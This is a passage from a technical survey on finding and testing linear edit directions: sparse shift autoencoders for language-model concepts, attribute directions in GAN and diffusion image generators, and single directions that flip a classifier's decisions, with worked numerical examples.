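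A more flexible edit also needs more data, since a full matrix could fit 250 pairs perfectly and still fail on new questions. Freenor and Alvarez's rotated arcs move sentence vectors in a direction that depends on the starting point, but they did hardly better than a mean difference vector. That comparison didn't involve steering, so it doesn't show whether input-dependent edits would help with the behaviours that a constant vector steers badly.

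Tan and colleagues offer another explanation for these behaviours. The model may have several separate representations for what people regard as one behaviour. The best remedy could then be to use several straight directions instead of a curved one, but finding them requires a way to separate changes that occur together.

### Pairs that differ in several concepts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, show that this is possible under certain conditions, even if every pair differs in more than one concept. Their example is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in tone, colour and texture but not in shape or object. Such pairs are easy to collect, for example by matching up sentences from Wikipedia, and nobody has to label what changed.

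Averaging the differences would not work here. If the pairs have no natural order, changes from pink to grey cancel changes from grey to pink. If they do have an order, the average mixes the concepts.

The method of Joshi and colleagues starts from the assumption that a text's vector is a linear function of its concepts. The difference between two texts is then a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how much that concept changed:

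difference = (change in tone) × **t** + (change in colour) × **c** + (change in texture) × **x**

Concepts that don't change within a pair drop out of the difference between its activations. A model may represent far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, in which case they could not all be read from a single vector. To read the concepts that do vary from the differences, it is enough that their directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The number of varying concepts therefore can't exceed the number of dimensions.

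An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Joshi and colleagues train one on the differences, with one number for each varying concept. If the differences span these concepts, perfect reconstruction guarantees that the autoencoder has found the right subspace, but not the right directions within it. For example, if **c** and **x** are the directions for colour and texture, **c** + **x** and **c** − **x** can rebuild any combination of the two just as well.

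To remove this ambiguity, the training limits how many of the numbers can be nonzero, on average across pairs. A pair that differs only in colour needs one nonzero number with the correct directions, but two with **c** + **x** and **c** − **x**. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the limit equals the true average number of changed concepts, only the correct directions can satisfy it.

The proof also requires that, for any two varying concepts, each changes in at least one pair where the other stays the same. If colour and texture always change together, no method can tell them apart from these data. The requirement is met even if every pair changes all the varying concepts except one, as long as each concept stays the same in some pair.

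The direction for colour can be found even if no pair changes colour alone. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) for colour, (1, 1, 0) for texture and (0, 1, 1) for tone, and each pair changes exactly two of these attributes. When a pair changes colour and texture, its difference lies in the plane where the third coordinate is zero. When a pair changes colour and tone, its difference lies in the plane where the second and third coordinates are equal. These planes meet in the line through (1, 0, 0), the direction for colour. The directions don't have to be perpendicular.

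Finally, the sizes of the changes must vary continuously and independently enough to fill each plane. If colour and texture always changed by the same amount, all their differences would lie along **c** + **x**, and the autoencoder could treat this combination as one concept. Concepts with only two values, such as male and female, don't strictly meet this condition, although Joshi and colleagues say a weaker, more technical condition is also enough.

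The method recovers the directions only up to order and scale, so it doesn't identify which direction is colour, which way along it leads from pink to grey, or how far to move. A researcher has to look at examples to label each direction, and choose a multiplier to use it as a steering vector.

In practice, nobody knows the true number of varying concepts or how many change in an average pair. Training also limits the sum of the numbers' absolute values rather than how many are nonzero, because a count doesn't change smoothly and so provides no useful gradient. The proof doesn't cover this substitute. Joshi and colleagues report that the method still recovered the concepts reasonably well when the autoencoder had more numbers than concepts. Across several language datasets and models, the method often predicted the vector of the changed text better than ordinary sparse autoencoders, which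 work on the vectors themselves, and better than some steering methods that need labelled pairs.

These tests used vectors from the end of the model's last layer, whereas Tan and colleagues and Braun steered in the middle layers. The method assumes that every concept is linear, so it could help with a behaviour that combines several consistent directions, but not with a behaviour that has no consistent direction.

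## Attribute directions in image generators

In an image generator, we can see what adding a vector does. The first well-known examples came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. The second network learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs, while the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. After training, every point in the latent space gives a picture, and nearby points usually give similar ones.

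Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator on about 350,000 faces, with 100 numbers per latent vector. They then tried the kind of arithmetic that Mikolov and colleagues had used for words:

smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man

Subtracting the latent vector of a neutral woman from that of a smiling woman, then adding that of a neutral man, gave a vector that the generator turned into a picture of a smiling man. Radford and colleagues averaged the latent vectors of three pictures for each term, because single pictures gave unstable results. A latent vector determines the whole picture, so the difference between one smiling woman and one neutral woman also includes differences in hair, pose and lighting. If these vary independently, averaging three pictures reduces them by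 about 42%. The same arithmetic on the pixels gave only a noisy overlap of faces, because the faces don't line up.

Averaging over more faces reduces the noise further. *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks* (2018) describes a "smile vector", the average of 1,000 smiling faces minus the average of 1,000 unsmiling ones. Averaging this many reduces independent differences between the faces by a factor of about 32. But if the smiling group contains more women than the unsmiling group, adding the vector also makes a face look more female.

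The sum for the smiling man uses only the averages of three groups, so it doesn't show that individual people's differences are parallel. In another experiment, Radford and colleagues came closer to testing a single direction as an edit. They made a "turn" vector from faces looking left and right, and adding multiples of it to random faces reliably turned them. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smile arithmetic on a later GAN and also got the expected result. The evidence in each case is a selection of pictures rather than a success rate.

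### From a photograph back to a vector

Editing a real photograph this way first requires finding a latent vector that reproduces it, a step called inversion. One method starts with a trial vector, compares the generated picture with the photograph, adjusts the vector to reduce the error, and repeats. Another trains an encoder, a network that predicts the latent vector directly from the picture. In *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the first method took about three minutes per photograph and the second took less than 0.1 seconds, but the first better preserved the person's identity and facial details.

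Neither method is exact, because a generator can't produce every possible photograph. If we invert two photographs of the same person, one smiling and one not, the difference vector includes the errors of both inversions. Generated pictures don't have this problem, because their latent vectors are already known.

### Boundaries, components and text prompts

Later methods don't need hand-picked example pictures for each term of a sum. The table summarises three of them, one of which has two versions.

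| Method | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | Random latent vectors and an attribute classifier | Fit a flat boundary between pictures with and without the attribute | The direction perpendicular to the boundary |
| GANSpace | Random latent vectors | Find the directions of greatest variation | A ranked list of directions for a person to label |
| StyleCLIP, mapper | A text prompt and training pictures | Train a network to predict an edit from a picture's vector | A separate step for each picture |
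| StyleCLIP, global | Text for the target and for a neutral version | Measure which of the generator's settings move pictures towards the target text | One direction for all pictures |

For InterFaceGAN, Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score them for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and used 70% of them to fit a flat boundary between the two groups in latent space. The unit vector **n** perpendicular to this boundary is the attribute's direction. To edit a face with latent vector **z**, they generated a new image from **z** + α**n**, where α sets the strength of the edit.

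An earlier version of the work, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019), reports how well the flat boundaries fit. Their accuracy was 95.6% to 100% on held-out faces with extreme scores, but fell to between 75.3% for age and 90.3% for pose on the 480,000 remaining faces. Many of these remaining faces are ambiguous, such as middle-aged ones, and the classifier makes mistakes, so the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the true boundary is curved.

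The boundary gives the same direction as the averages that Radford and colleagues used if the true boundary is flat and the latent vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution that spreads evenly in all directions around the origin. Positions parallel to the boundary then average to zero in both groups, so the difference between the group averages is perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary is curved or the distribution is uneven, the two directions can differ.

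The direction also works only over a limited range. In 512 dimensions, fewer than one in a million random latent vectors lie more than 5 units from a given boundary through the origin. When Shen and colleagues moved faces further than this, the result no longer looked like the same person.

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal component analysis to look for directions without a classifier. This method can't work in a space where the vectors spread evenly, so for StyleGAN, a widely used family of face generators, they applied it to the intermediate space, where the distribution is uneven. The first component mainly changed gender, while the second changed gender and head rotation together.

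They also compared principal components with random directions. In a cat generator, keeping the first eight components fixed and randomising the other 504 preserved the pose but changed the cat's appearance. Fixing eight random directions preserved almost nothing. So the leading components strongly affect the image, but a direction of large variation need not correspond to a single concept. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled, changing several attributes at once. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, gave cleaner edits.

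*StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the classifier with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common vector space. To turn cars into sports cars, for example, its global method averages the CLIP vectors for "a car" and "a sports car" separately over many sentence templates, then subtracts the first average from the second. It then varies the generator's channels, the individual coordinates of its internal style settings, one at a time and measures how far each change moves the picture's CLIP vector along the text difference, averaged over 100 pairs of pictures. Channels with a large enough effect make up the direction.

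The threshold for "large enough" affects which other attributes change. With a high threshold, the "grey hair" edit changed only the hair, while a lower one also added wrinkles and changed the shape of the face.

### Edits computed separately for each face

StyleCLIP's mapper provides the most direct measurement of a shared direction in these generators, because it is free to choose a different step for every face. The mapper is a network trained for one text prompt. Its training rewards steps that bring the picture's CLIP vector closer to that of the prompt, and penalises long steps and, for most prompts, changes to the person's identity. Patashnik and colleagues inverted a test set of celebrity photographs, ran the mappers on them, and calculated the cosine between the steps for every two photographs. These are the averages:

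| Prompt | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Afro | 0.84 |
| Curly hair | 0.84 |
| Beyoncé | 0.83 |
| Mohawk | 0.82 |
| Bob cut | 0.82 |
| Surprised | 0.79 |
| Taylor Swift | 0.77 |
| Purple hair | 0.73 |

The angles between the steps are typically about 33 to 43 degrees, equivalent to cosines of about 0.84 to 0.73. These cosines are far above those of random vectors in the extended latent space where the mappers work. That space has 9,216 dimensions, 512 for each of the generator's 18 layers, and two random vectors in it typically have a cosine about 0.01 from zero. The cosines between the steps are also far above those for English inflections in word2vec.

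Word2vec's difference vectors came from separate pairs of words, whereas a single mapper network produced all the steps for a prompt. If the mapper ignored the photograph and always gave the same step, the cosine between steps would be 1. The high cosines therefore show that similar steps are good enough for many faces, but not that the best step for each face points in nearly the same direction. Optimising the step for each face separately would give more independent steps. The cosine between steps for different prompts would also be a useful baseline, since all the edits might share a component unrelated to hair or surprise.

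The cosines also allow the steps to differ between faces. If all the steps for a prompt have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.82, about 82% of their squared length lies along the common direction, and the other 18% varies from face to face. This variation can affect the result. For the prompt "Trump", StyleCLIP's global direction produced visible features such as blonde hair and squinting eyes, but not his identity, which the mapper captured better. For "without wrinkles", the global direction succeeded and the mapper failed. Patashnik and colleagues attribute this failure to the space in which the mapper works, so this isn't a clean comparison between one direction and many.

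The same vector can have different effects on different pictures. In Härkönen and colleagues' experiments, a direction that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child's face, and makeup directions had little or no effect on male faces. In BigGAN, a generator of many kinds of objects and scenes, one direction made pictures bluer, which could look like winter in one category and night in another.

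### The same pictures in bent coordinates

In the last layer of a language model, the coordinate changes discussed earlier are linear, so they keep parallel differences parallel. A generator allows more freedom. If a smooth, invertible function φ gives every latent vector **z** a new position **u** = φ(**z**), we can undo the change before running the generator G:

new generator(**u**) = G(φ⁻¹(**u**))

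The new generator produces exactly the same pictures, but φ can bend straight lines.

For example, suppose a latent vector has three coordinates, for smile, hair colour and age. Changing a face from unsmiling to smiling moves it from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) in the first two coordinates, whatever its age. Now rotate these two coordinates by an angle that increases smoothly with age, from 0 degrees for the youngest faces to 90 degrees for the oldest. The same change is now

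youngest: (−1, 0) to (1, 0), a difference of (2, 0)

oldest: (0, −1) to (0, 1), a difference of (0, 2)

The differences were identical before and are now perpendicular, although the pictures are unchanged. The straight path from a young smiling face to an old smiling face is now a spiral.

If the original latent vectors follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, equal in all directions, the twisted ones do too, because rotating by an angle that depends only on age does not change this distribution. We therefore cannot tell which version is right from the distribution of inputs or outputs. If real generators have straight attribute directions, the cause must be the network's design or how it learns.

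The example also shows that an accurate flat boundary is not evidence of parallel differences. The line where the first two coordinates add up to zero separates the smiling faces from the unsmiling ones at every age, and its normal points along (1, 1). Adding (1.5, 1.5) to the youngest unsmiling face gives (0.5, 1.5), which makes it smile but also moves its hair colour by 1.5. Adding the same vector to the oldest unsmiling face gives (1.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.5, −1.5) when we undo the rotation. This face also smiles, but its hair colour moves by 1.5 in the opposite direction.

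### StyleGAN's two latent spaces

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, designed StyleGAN with two latent spaces, each with 512 dimensions. StyleGAN samples a random vector from the input space, Z, and an eight-layer mapping network turns it into a vector in the intermediate space, W. This vector controls every layer of the network that generates the image.

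Karras and colleagues argue that Z has to be warped. Suppose the training photographs include no men with long hair. The vectors in Z follow a fixed distribution that leaves no gap for this combination, so the space has to curve to exclude it. W has no fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the warping. Karras and colleagues expect training to encourage this, because realistic images should be easier to generate from a representation in which attributes vary separately.

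To test this, they generated 200,000 faces, labelled them with classifiers for 40 attributes, and dropped the half with the least confident labels for each attribute. They then fitted a flat boundary for each attribute and measured how much uncertainty about the label remains when we know which side a face is on. The separability score is the exponential of the total uncertainty across all 40 attributes. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 1.

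| Generator | Z | W |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | 10.78 | – |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | 170.29 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | 9.88 | – |
| Style-based, 8-layer mapping network | – | 3.79 |

The second row is the most informative because it compares two spaces of the same network, and therefore the same pictures. The exponential exaggerates the gap, since the total uncertainty before applying it is about 2.7 times as high in Z as in W. Straight paths in W also produced smoother changes than the corresponding paths in Z. For this network, their average perceptual length was 324.5 in W and 896.2 in Z.

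These scores measure separation and smoothness, and the twisted coordinates showed that separation alone doesn't make differences parallel. Edits provide some further evidence. Shen and colleagues used a face recognition network to score how much an edit changed a person's identity, from 0 to 1. For StyleGAN, editing in W instead of Z reduced the change from 0.47 to 0.28 for age and from 0.51 to 0.40 for gender, but increased it from 0.41 to 0.46 for pose. Edits in the two spaces looked similar close to the boundary. Further away, turning a head in Z also changed the person's skin colour, while edits in W were more robust.

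### Glasses that come with age

When Shen and colleagues made generated faces look older, some of the faces gained glasses. Age and glasses are correlated in the training photographs, and the generated faces closely reproduce such correlations. The angles between attribute directions follow a similar pattern in Progressive GAN, an older generator with only an input space.

Shen and colleagues reduce the entanglement by projection. If **n**₁ is the direction for age and **n**₂ the direction for glasses, both of length 1, they replace the age direction with

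**n**₁ − (**n**₁·**n**₂)**n**₂

This removes the part of the age direction that points towards glasses. Let **n**₁ be (0.8, 0.6) and **n**₂ be (0, 1), so their dot product is 0.6. A face's score for each attribute is the dot product of its vector with the attribute's direction, and a positive score means old or wearing glasses. A young face without glasses is at (0, −1), with scores of −0.6 for age and −1 for glasses. The projected direction is

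(0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0)

| | Position | Age score | Glasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original face | (0, −1) | −0.6 | −1 |
| After adding 2**n**₁ | (1.6, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| After adding twice the projected direction | (1.6, −1) | 0.68 | −1 |

The ordinary edit makes the face old and adds glasses. The projected edit makes it old without adding glasses, but the age score rises by only 1.28 instead of 2, because the projection removes the part of the age direction that lies along the glasses direction. To get the full increase, we must multiply the projected step by 1.56. This factor grows as the two directions get closer to parallel, and if they are parallel, nothing remains after the projection.

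Projection removes only the side effects that the two flat boundaries capture. In StyleGAN's W space, almost all the attribute directions are already perpendicular, so projection hardly changes them, yet making people older could still add glasses. Side effects can also be asymmetric, even though the cosine between two directions is the same both ways. In Progressive GAN, editing age barely affected the glasses score, but adding glasses raised the age score a lot. This can happen even with flat boundaries if one score rises faster than the other for the same distance moved.

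Another remedy, used in GANSpace, is to change the latent vector for only some of the generator's layers. The second component for faces rotated the head and also changed gender when applied to all layers, but gave a fairly pure rotation when applied to only the first three.

### One edit for every step of a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts with a picture of pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. It has no short latent vector like a GAN's, so researchers have either added one or looked for one inside the network.

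Diffusion Autoencoders, which Preechakul and colleagues introduced in 2022, add a semantic code to a diffusion model. An encoder compresses a photograph into this code of 512 numbers, which the model uses at every step. The starting noise supplies the remaining details, such as the exact position of individual hairs. To invert a photograph, one computes its semantic code, then runs the steps backwards to recover the noise. As in InterFaceGAN, the normal of a flat boundary between codes with and without an attribute can serve as an edit direction. Moving the code in this direction applies the same edit at every step.

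Kwon and colleagues (2023) instead used a space that ordinary diffusion models already have. The U-Net, the network that predicts the noise, compresses the picture and then expands it again. The values at its narrowest point, in the middle layers, form the h-space. According to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), these values determine most of the picture's high-level content but not the whole picture, and adding a difference vector to them can add a smile. The network computes new values at each step, so an edit could need a different vector each time.

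The edit has to enter the calculation in a particular way. At each step, the model uses its noise prediction ε twice: to estimate the finished picture (P) and to put some of the noise back (D). In the version without fresh randomness, the next picture is

√ᾱ′ × P + D, with P = (x − √(1 − ᾱ) ε) / √ᾱ and D = √(1 − ᾱ′) ε

where x is the current picture, and ᾱ and ᾱ′ measure how much of the signal is present before and after the step. Suppose ᾱ is 0.50 and ᾱ′ is 0.52, and an edit raises the predicted noise by 1 at some pixel. The first term falls by 0.72 and the second rises by 0.69, so the two effects almost cancel. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the edited h-space values only for P, which leaves the full change of −0.72. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that the edit is confined to the interval in which the model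 generates high-level content. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still uses this formula, with the edit in the early steps, ordinary steps after that, and some fresh noise at the end.

Kwon and colleagues used CLIP to train a small network, much like StyleCLIP's mapper, to find an edit. They reported that the same change had similar effects on different pictures, and that averaging the changes over pictures, and even over time steps, gave nearly the same results. These findings support using a single vector as an edit, but they are weaker evidence that the separate changes were parallel.

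*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that different artists' works form clusters in h-space that stay well separated as noise increases, and concludes that the space has stable meanings that transfer across time steps. But the clusters could stay separate while the direction between them rotates, as the direction for smiling did in the twisted coordinates. A direct test would be to take the difference vector between two clusters at one time step and apply it at others.

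### Edits in flow-based generators

Newer generators such as Flux, a text-to-image model, use rectified flow. During training, each image is mixed with random noise in varying proportions. The mixtures lie on a straight line between the image and the noise, and the network learns to move along such lines. Because these lines connect noise to images, they don't imply that a smile can be added to an image by moving in a straight line.

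*FluxSpace* (Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, 2024) edits the outputs of the model's attention layers, which combine information from the text and the image. To add a smile, it computes a layer's output with the original prompt, with the prompt "smile", and with no prompt. It removes the part of the "smile" output that is parallel to the no-prompt output, then adds a multiple of the remainder to the original output. InterFaceGAN uses the same projection formula, but in *FluxSpace* the removed vector depends on the picture.

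The resulting direction can therefore differ between pictures even if the "smile" output doesn't. If that output is (3, 4) for two pictures, and the no-prompt outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the edit vectors are (0, 4) and (3, 0), which are perpendicular. The method also recomputes the vector at every time step. Dalva and colleagues show edits such as smiles, glasses and changes of age that largely preserve the person's identity, and say that the method assumes the attention outputs are linear. But each vector is made for one picture and one time step, so successful edits don't test whether a fixed vector would work for others. One could test this by averaging the edit vectors from some pictures and applying the average to new ones, as Kwon and colleagues did in h-space.

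## A single direction that changes a classifier's decision on every image

Shen and colleagues used a classifier to find a direction that adds a smile. Researchers can also use edited images to explain the classifier itself. *Explaining in Style* (2021) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that if the input had been different in some easily described way, the classifier's output would have been different too. For example, larger pupils might lower a classifier's probability for "cat" by 10%. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) adds that the edited image should look plausible and stay close to the original. These conditions rule out replacing the cat with an arbitrary dog, which changes everything at once. They also rule out adversarial examples, in which slight changes that people can't interpret make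 the classifier give the wrong answer.

Most methods search for a new edit for each image. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, instead looked for one direction that changes a classifier's decision on a whole dataset, and found directions that do so for more than 95% of faces. A success rate this high is possible even if the classifier's decision has no single shared direction.

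### From one face to a direction

Sobieski and Biecek edit the 512-number semantic code of a Diffusion Autoencoder and leave the starting noise unchanged. They treat the classifier as a black box, so they can see its output for any image but not its internal calculations. Its score is positive for the image's current class and negative for the other, and the aim is to minimise

loss = score of the edited image + λ × visual distance from the original

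The visual distance is LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two pictures look to people. The main experiments set λ to 1. With λ at 2 or 4, the edits stayed so close to the original that the classifier's decision didn't change.

The search for a direction needs only one source image. Sobieski and Biecek add thousands of random vectors to its code, one at a time, generate a picture from each result, and record the classifier's score and the visual distance. They then train a small network, the proxy, to predict these two numbers from the code. The proxy's derivatives are easy to calculate, unlike the black-box classifier's. About 8,000 variants of the source image were enough for most settings, and about 1,000 gave nearly as good a result.

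The g-direction is the gradient of the proxy's predicted loss at the source image, and moving against it lowers the loss fastest. The visual distance is close to its minimum there, so the gradient mainly reflects the classifier's score. The h-directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Sobieski and Biecek rank them by the absolute value of their eigenvalues.

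For example, suppose the code has two coordinates, and the loss near the source image at (0, 0) is

2z₁ + z₁² − 3z₂²

The gradient is (2, 0), and a step of length 1 against it lowers the loss by 1. The Hessian has eigenvalues of 2 and −6, so the first h-direction is (0, 1). A step of length 1 either way along it lowers the loss by 3, although the gradient has no component in this direction. If the last term were +3z₂², (0, 1) would still rank first, but moving along it would raise the loss. A direction can also rank high more because of the visual distance, which curves upwards around the source image, than because of the classifier's score.

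To edit another image, Sobieski and Biecek scale the direction to length 1, try 128 evenly spaced distances along it from 0 to 3, and keep the picture with the lowest loss. They use the same direction for every image but choose the distance separately for each, so this doesn't test whether one fixed vector works for all of them.

### Nearly every face changes class

The table gives results for CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs. TiME is another black-box method, while ACE uses the classifier's internal gradients. FID measures how far the edited images as a group are from real ones, and lower is better. Face similarity is 1 if the person looks the same to a recognition network.

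| Decision | Method | Flip rate | FID | Face similarity | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | g-direction | 96.0% | 9.47 | 0.82 | 4.51 |
| Age | TiME | 89.9% | 20.9 | 0.63 | 4.19 |
| Age | ACE | 95.0% | 5.31 | 0.81 | 1.53 |
| Smile | g-direction | 97.5% | 7.26 | 0.88 | 2.84 |
| Smile | TiME | 97.1% | 10.98 | 0.79 | 2.97 |
| Smile | ACE | 95.0% | 3.21 | 0.89 | 1.56 |

The g-direction flips slightly more decisions than ACE, but its pictures are less realistic and change two to three times as many facial attributes. The age direction changes an average of 4.51 attributes, so it is not a direction for one concept.

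Sobieski and Biecek also tested five classes of chest X-ray, using one g-direction for each. The flip rates were 91.4% for lung opacity, 91.1% for fluid around the lungs, 89.4% for support devices, 78.3% for collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and 74.7% for lung lesions.

The choice of source image made little difference to the flip rate. Sobieski and Biecek repeated the search for age with five source images and tested each g-direction on 128 faces. The average flip rate was 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, or about one face. The method also worked with two other image generators, though less consistently. With StyleGAN-XL it flipped 76% of age decisions and 92% of smile decisions, and with an adversarial autoencoder it flipped 71% and 98%.

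Sobieski and Biecek used a Diffusion Autoencoder trained only on celebrity faces to change a classifier's answer from "cowboy hat" to "sombrero" for 90% of images and from "banjo" to "acoustic guitar" for 88%. A network that has learned to draw faces is unlikely to draw guitars well, so some of these edits may work by changing details that affect the classifier but mean nothing to people. Sobieski and Biecek instead take the result as evidence that the method works on unfamiliar data.

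### A flat boundary and a circular one

Suppose first that the classifier's score is a linear function of the code, f(**z**) = **w**·**z** + b, so that the boundary between the classes is flat. Adding α**d** to an image's code changes its score by α **w**·**d**. The image reaches the boundary when

α = −f(**z**) / (**w**·**d**)

Any direction that isn't parallel to the boundary will therefore flip the classifier's decision on every image, given a long enough step with the right sign. For example, the score could be z₁ − 2, with two images at (1, 5) and (0, 0). The table gives each image's distance to the boundary, which the edit has to exceed.

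| Direction | From (1, 5) | From (0, 0) | Flip rate with steps up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.67 | 3.33 | 50% |
| (0.1, 0.995) | 10 | 20 | 0% |
| (0, 1) | never | never | 0% |

Without a limit on the step size, the first three directions would all have a flip rate of 100%. With a limit, the flip rate depends on the angle between the direction and the boundary and on how far the images are from the boundary. In 512 dimensions, a step in a random direction typically has to be about 23 times as long as the shortest one to cross the boundary. If the boundary is flat, Sobieski and Biecek's limit of 3 should exclude most random directions, except for images already close to the boundary. The flip rate of random directions under the same limit would be a useful baseline.

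When the boundary is flat, the shortest edits for all images on one side are parallel, so they share a direction. When the boundary is a circle, they don't. Let young faces lie inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and old faces outside it, and take four young faces at (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8), (−0.8, 0) and (0, −0.8). The shortest edit moves each face outwards by just over 0.2. The edits for neighbouring faces are perpendicular, those for opposite faces point in opposite directions, and the average of all four is zero.

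Yet the direction (1, 0) makes all four faces old. The distances to the boundary in that direction are 0.2, 0.6, 1.8 and 0.6, all within a limit of 3. Every other direction works too, because the circle is only 2 units wide. A flip rate of 100% is therefore possible even when the shortest edits have no direction in common.

Making old faces young is harder. A face at (0, 2) never enters the circle if it moves along (1, 0) in either direction. If old faces are spread evenly around a circle of radius 2, this direction can make only a third of them young. Separate flip rates for young-to-old and old-to-young changes would therefore help distinguish a flat boundary from a closed one, but Sobieski and Biecek report one combined figure for each decision.

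### Several directions that work

On a flat boundary, the gradient of an accurate proxy would point the same way for every source image. The g-directions that Sobieski and Biecek found for age all changed the skin in some way when applied to the same face, but had visibly different effects on the eyes and chin. This suggests that the directions differ, although we can't tell from the pictures by how much. They measured how different the pictures from their g- and h-directions looked, but didn't report cosines between the g-directions, which would show how close to parallel those directions are.

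The h-directions provide firmer evidence that more than one direction can change a face's class, because the eigenvectors of a Hessian are perpendicular by construction. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, the three best h-directions had flip rates of 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7%, which correspond to 117, 100 and 93 faces in a set of 128. These three groups must share at least 54 faces, which changed class along all three directions.

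A flat boundary could also produce this result. If its normal makes equal angles with three perpendicular directions, a step along any of them needs to be only 1.7 times as long as the shortest edit to cross the boundary. The flip rates are therefore strong evidence against a unique direction but weak evidence about the boundary's shape.

The g-direction isn't always the best choice either. For atelectasis, one h-direction flipped the classifier's decision on 99.2% of X-rays, compared with 78.3% for the g-direction. Steering vectors from different prompts could likewise point in very different directions yet have similar average effects. *DifCluE* (2025) deliberately derives several edit directions from clusters within each class in a Diffusion Autoencoder's latent space. Using several directions may suit a curved decision boundary better than using a single normal vector.

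One direction can change different images in different ways. The same g-direction for age altered a woman's skin and mouth, but in two men it mainly altered the upper lip. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the classifier associates moustaches with older men. If so, the changes share an effect on the classifier rather than any one visible attribute.

### Up to ten attributes per image

Sobieski and Biecek call StylEx, introduced in *Explaining in Style*, an exception among earlier methods because it also looks for changes that work across images. StylEx finds a separate direction for each visible attribute that affects the classifier's decision, such as glasses or the shape of a cat's ears.

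It first trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with an encoder. The generator receives the classifier's output as an extra input, and the training penalises any reconstructed image that the classifier scores differently from the original. This makes the generator reproduce details that the classifier relies on. A search then raises and lowers each of the generator's style coordinates in many images and selects the one with the largest average effect on the classifier. The method sets aside the images whose classification this coordinate is enough to change and repeats the search on the rest. It discards a coordinate if raising and lowering it both increase the average probability of the target class. This could happen if the classifier's decision boundary curves around the images, so that moving either way leads towards the target class.

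The table shows the share of 1,000 images whose classification changed when StylEx edited up to ten attributes, for generators trained with and without the classifier.

| Classifier | With the classifier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% |

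Without the classifier, the generator made only healthy-looking retinas, so it could not show the disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that StylEx needed 40 attributes to flip 94% of the images. The age results look close to the 96.0% for a single g-direction, but the two methods used different photographs and classifiers.

The main advantage of StylEx is that people can understand its edits. Participants who saw animations of two attributes matched a further example to the right one 98.3% of the time for the age classifier. When asked to describe the attribute with the largest effect on perceived age, they all used the word "glasses". The attributes with the largest effect on one particular face were not always those with the largest average effect. The edits therefore fit only the weakest version of the shared-direction claim, that they all lie in a small subspace. The disadvantages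 of StylEx are that it needs access to the classifier's internals and has to train a new generator for each classifier.

### Choosing the direction first

If many directions can flip a decision, one can choose a meaningful direction and then work out how far to move along it. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) does this with a system called DiDAE, which keeps an existing image encoder, such as CLIP, fixed and trains a diffusion model to turn the encoder's vectors back into images. A "dictionary" supplies the directions. If the training images have attribute labels, DiDAE rotates the coordinate axes to match the labels as closely as possible. Otherwise, it uses the directions along which the vectors vary most.

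DiDAE then approximates the classifier with a linear score **w**·**z**. For a chosen direction **v**, it adds

−2 (**w**·**z**) / (**w**·**v**) **v**

This is twice the distance to a flat boundary, so it reverses the score exactly. For example, let **w** be (1, 0), **z** be (−1, 3) and **v** be (0.6, 0.8). The edit (2, 2.67) moves the image to (1, 5.67) and changes its score from −1 to 1. The calculation needs no search, and each direction requires only one new picture.

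The step becomes very large if **v** is nearly parallel to the boundary. The extended version in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves the chosen component to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, and uses the distance formula only to check whether this crosses the boundary. Each component stays within its normal range, although the combination may still be unusual.

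Moving an image directly across the classifier's decision boundary can change several attributes at once, as it did with age and glasses. In Bender and colleagues' example, a classifier for blond hair also relies on gender and makeup, because these are correlated with blond hair in the training photographs. DiDAE instead produces a separate picture for each attribute, changing only that attribute, which shows whether gender alone can change the classifier's decision about hair.

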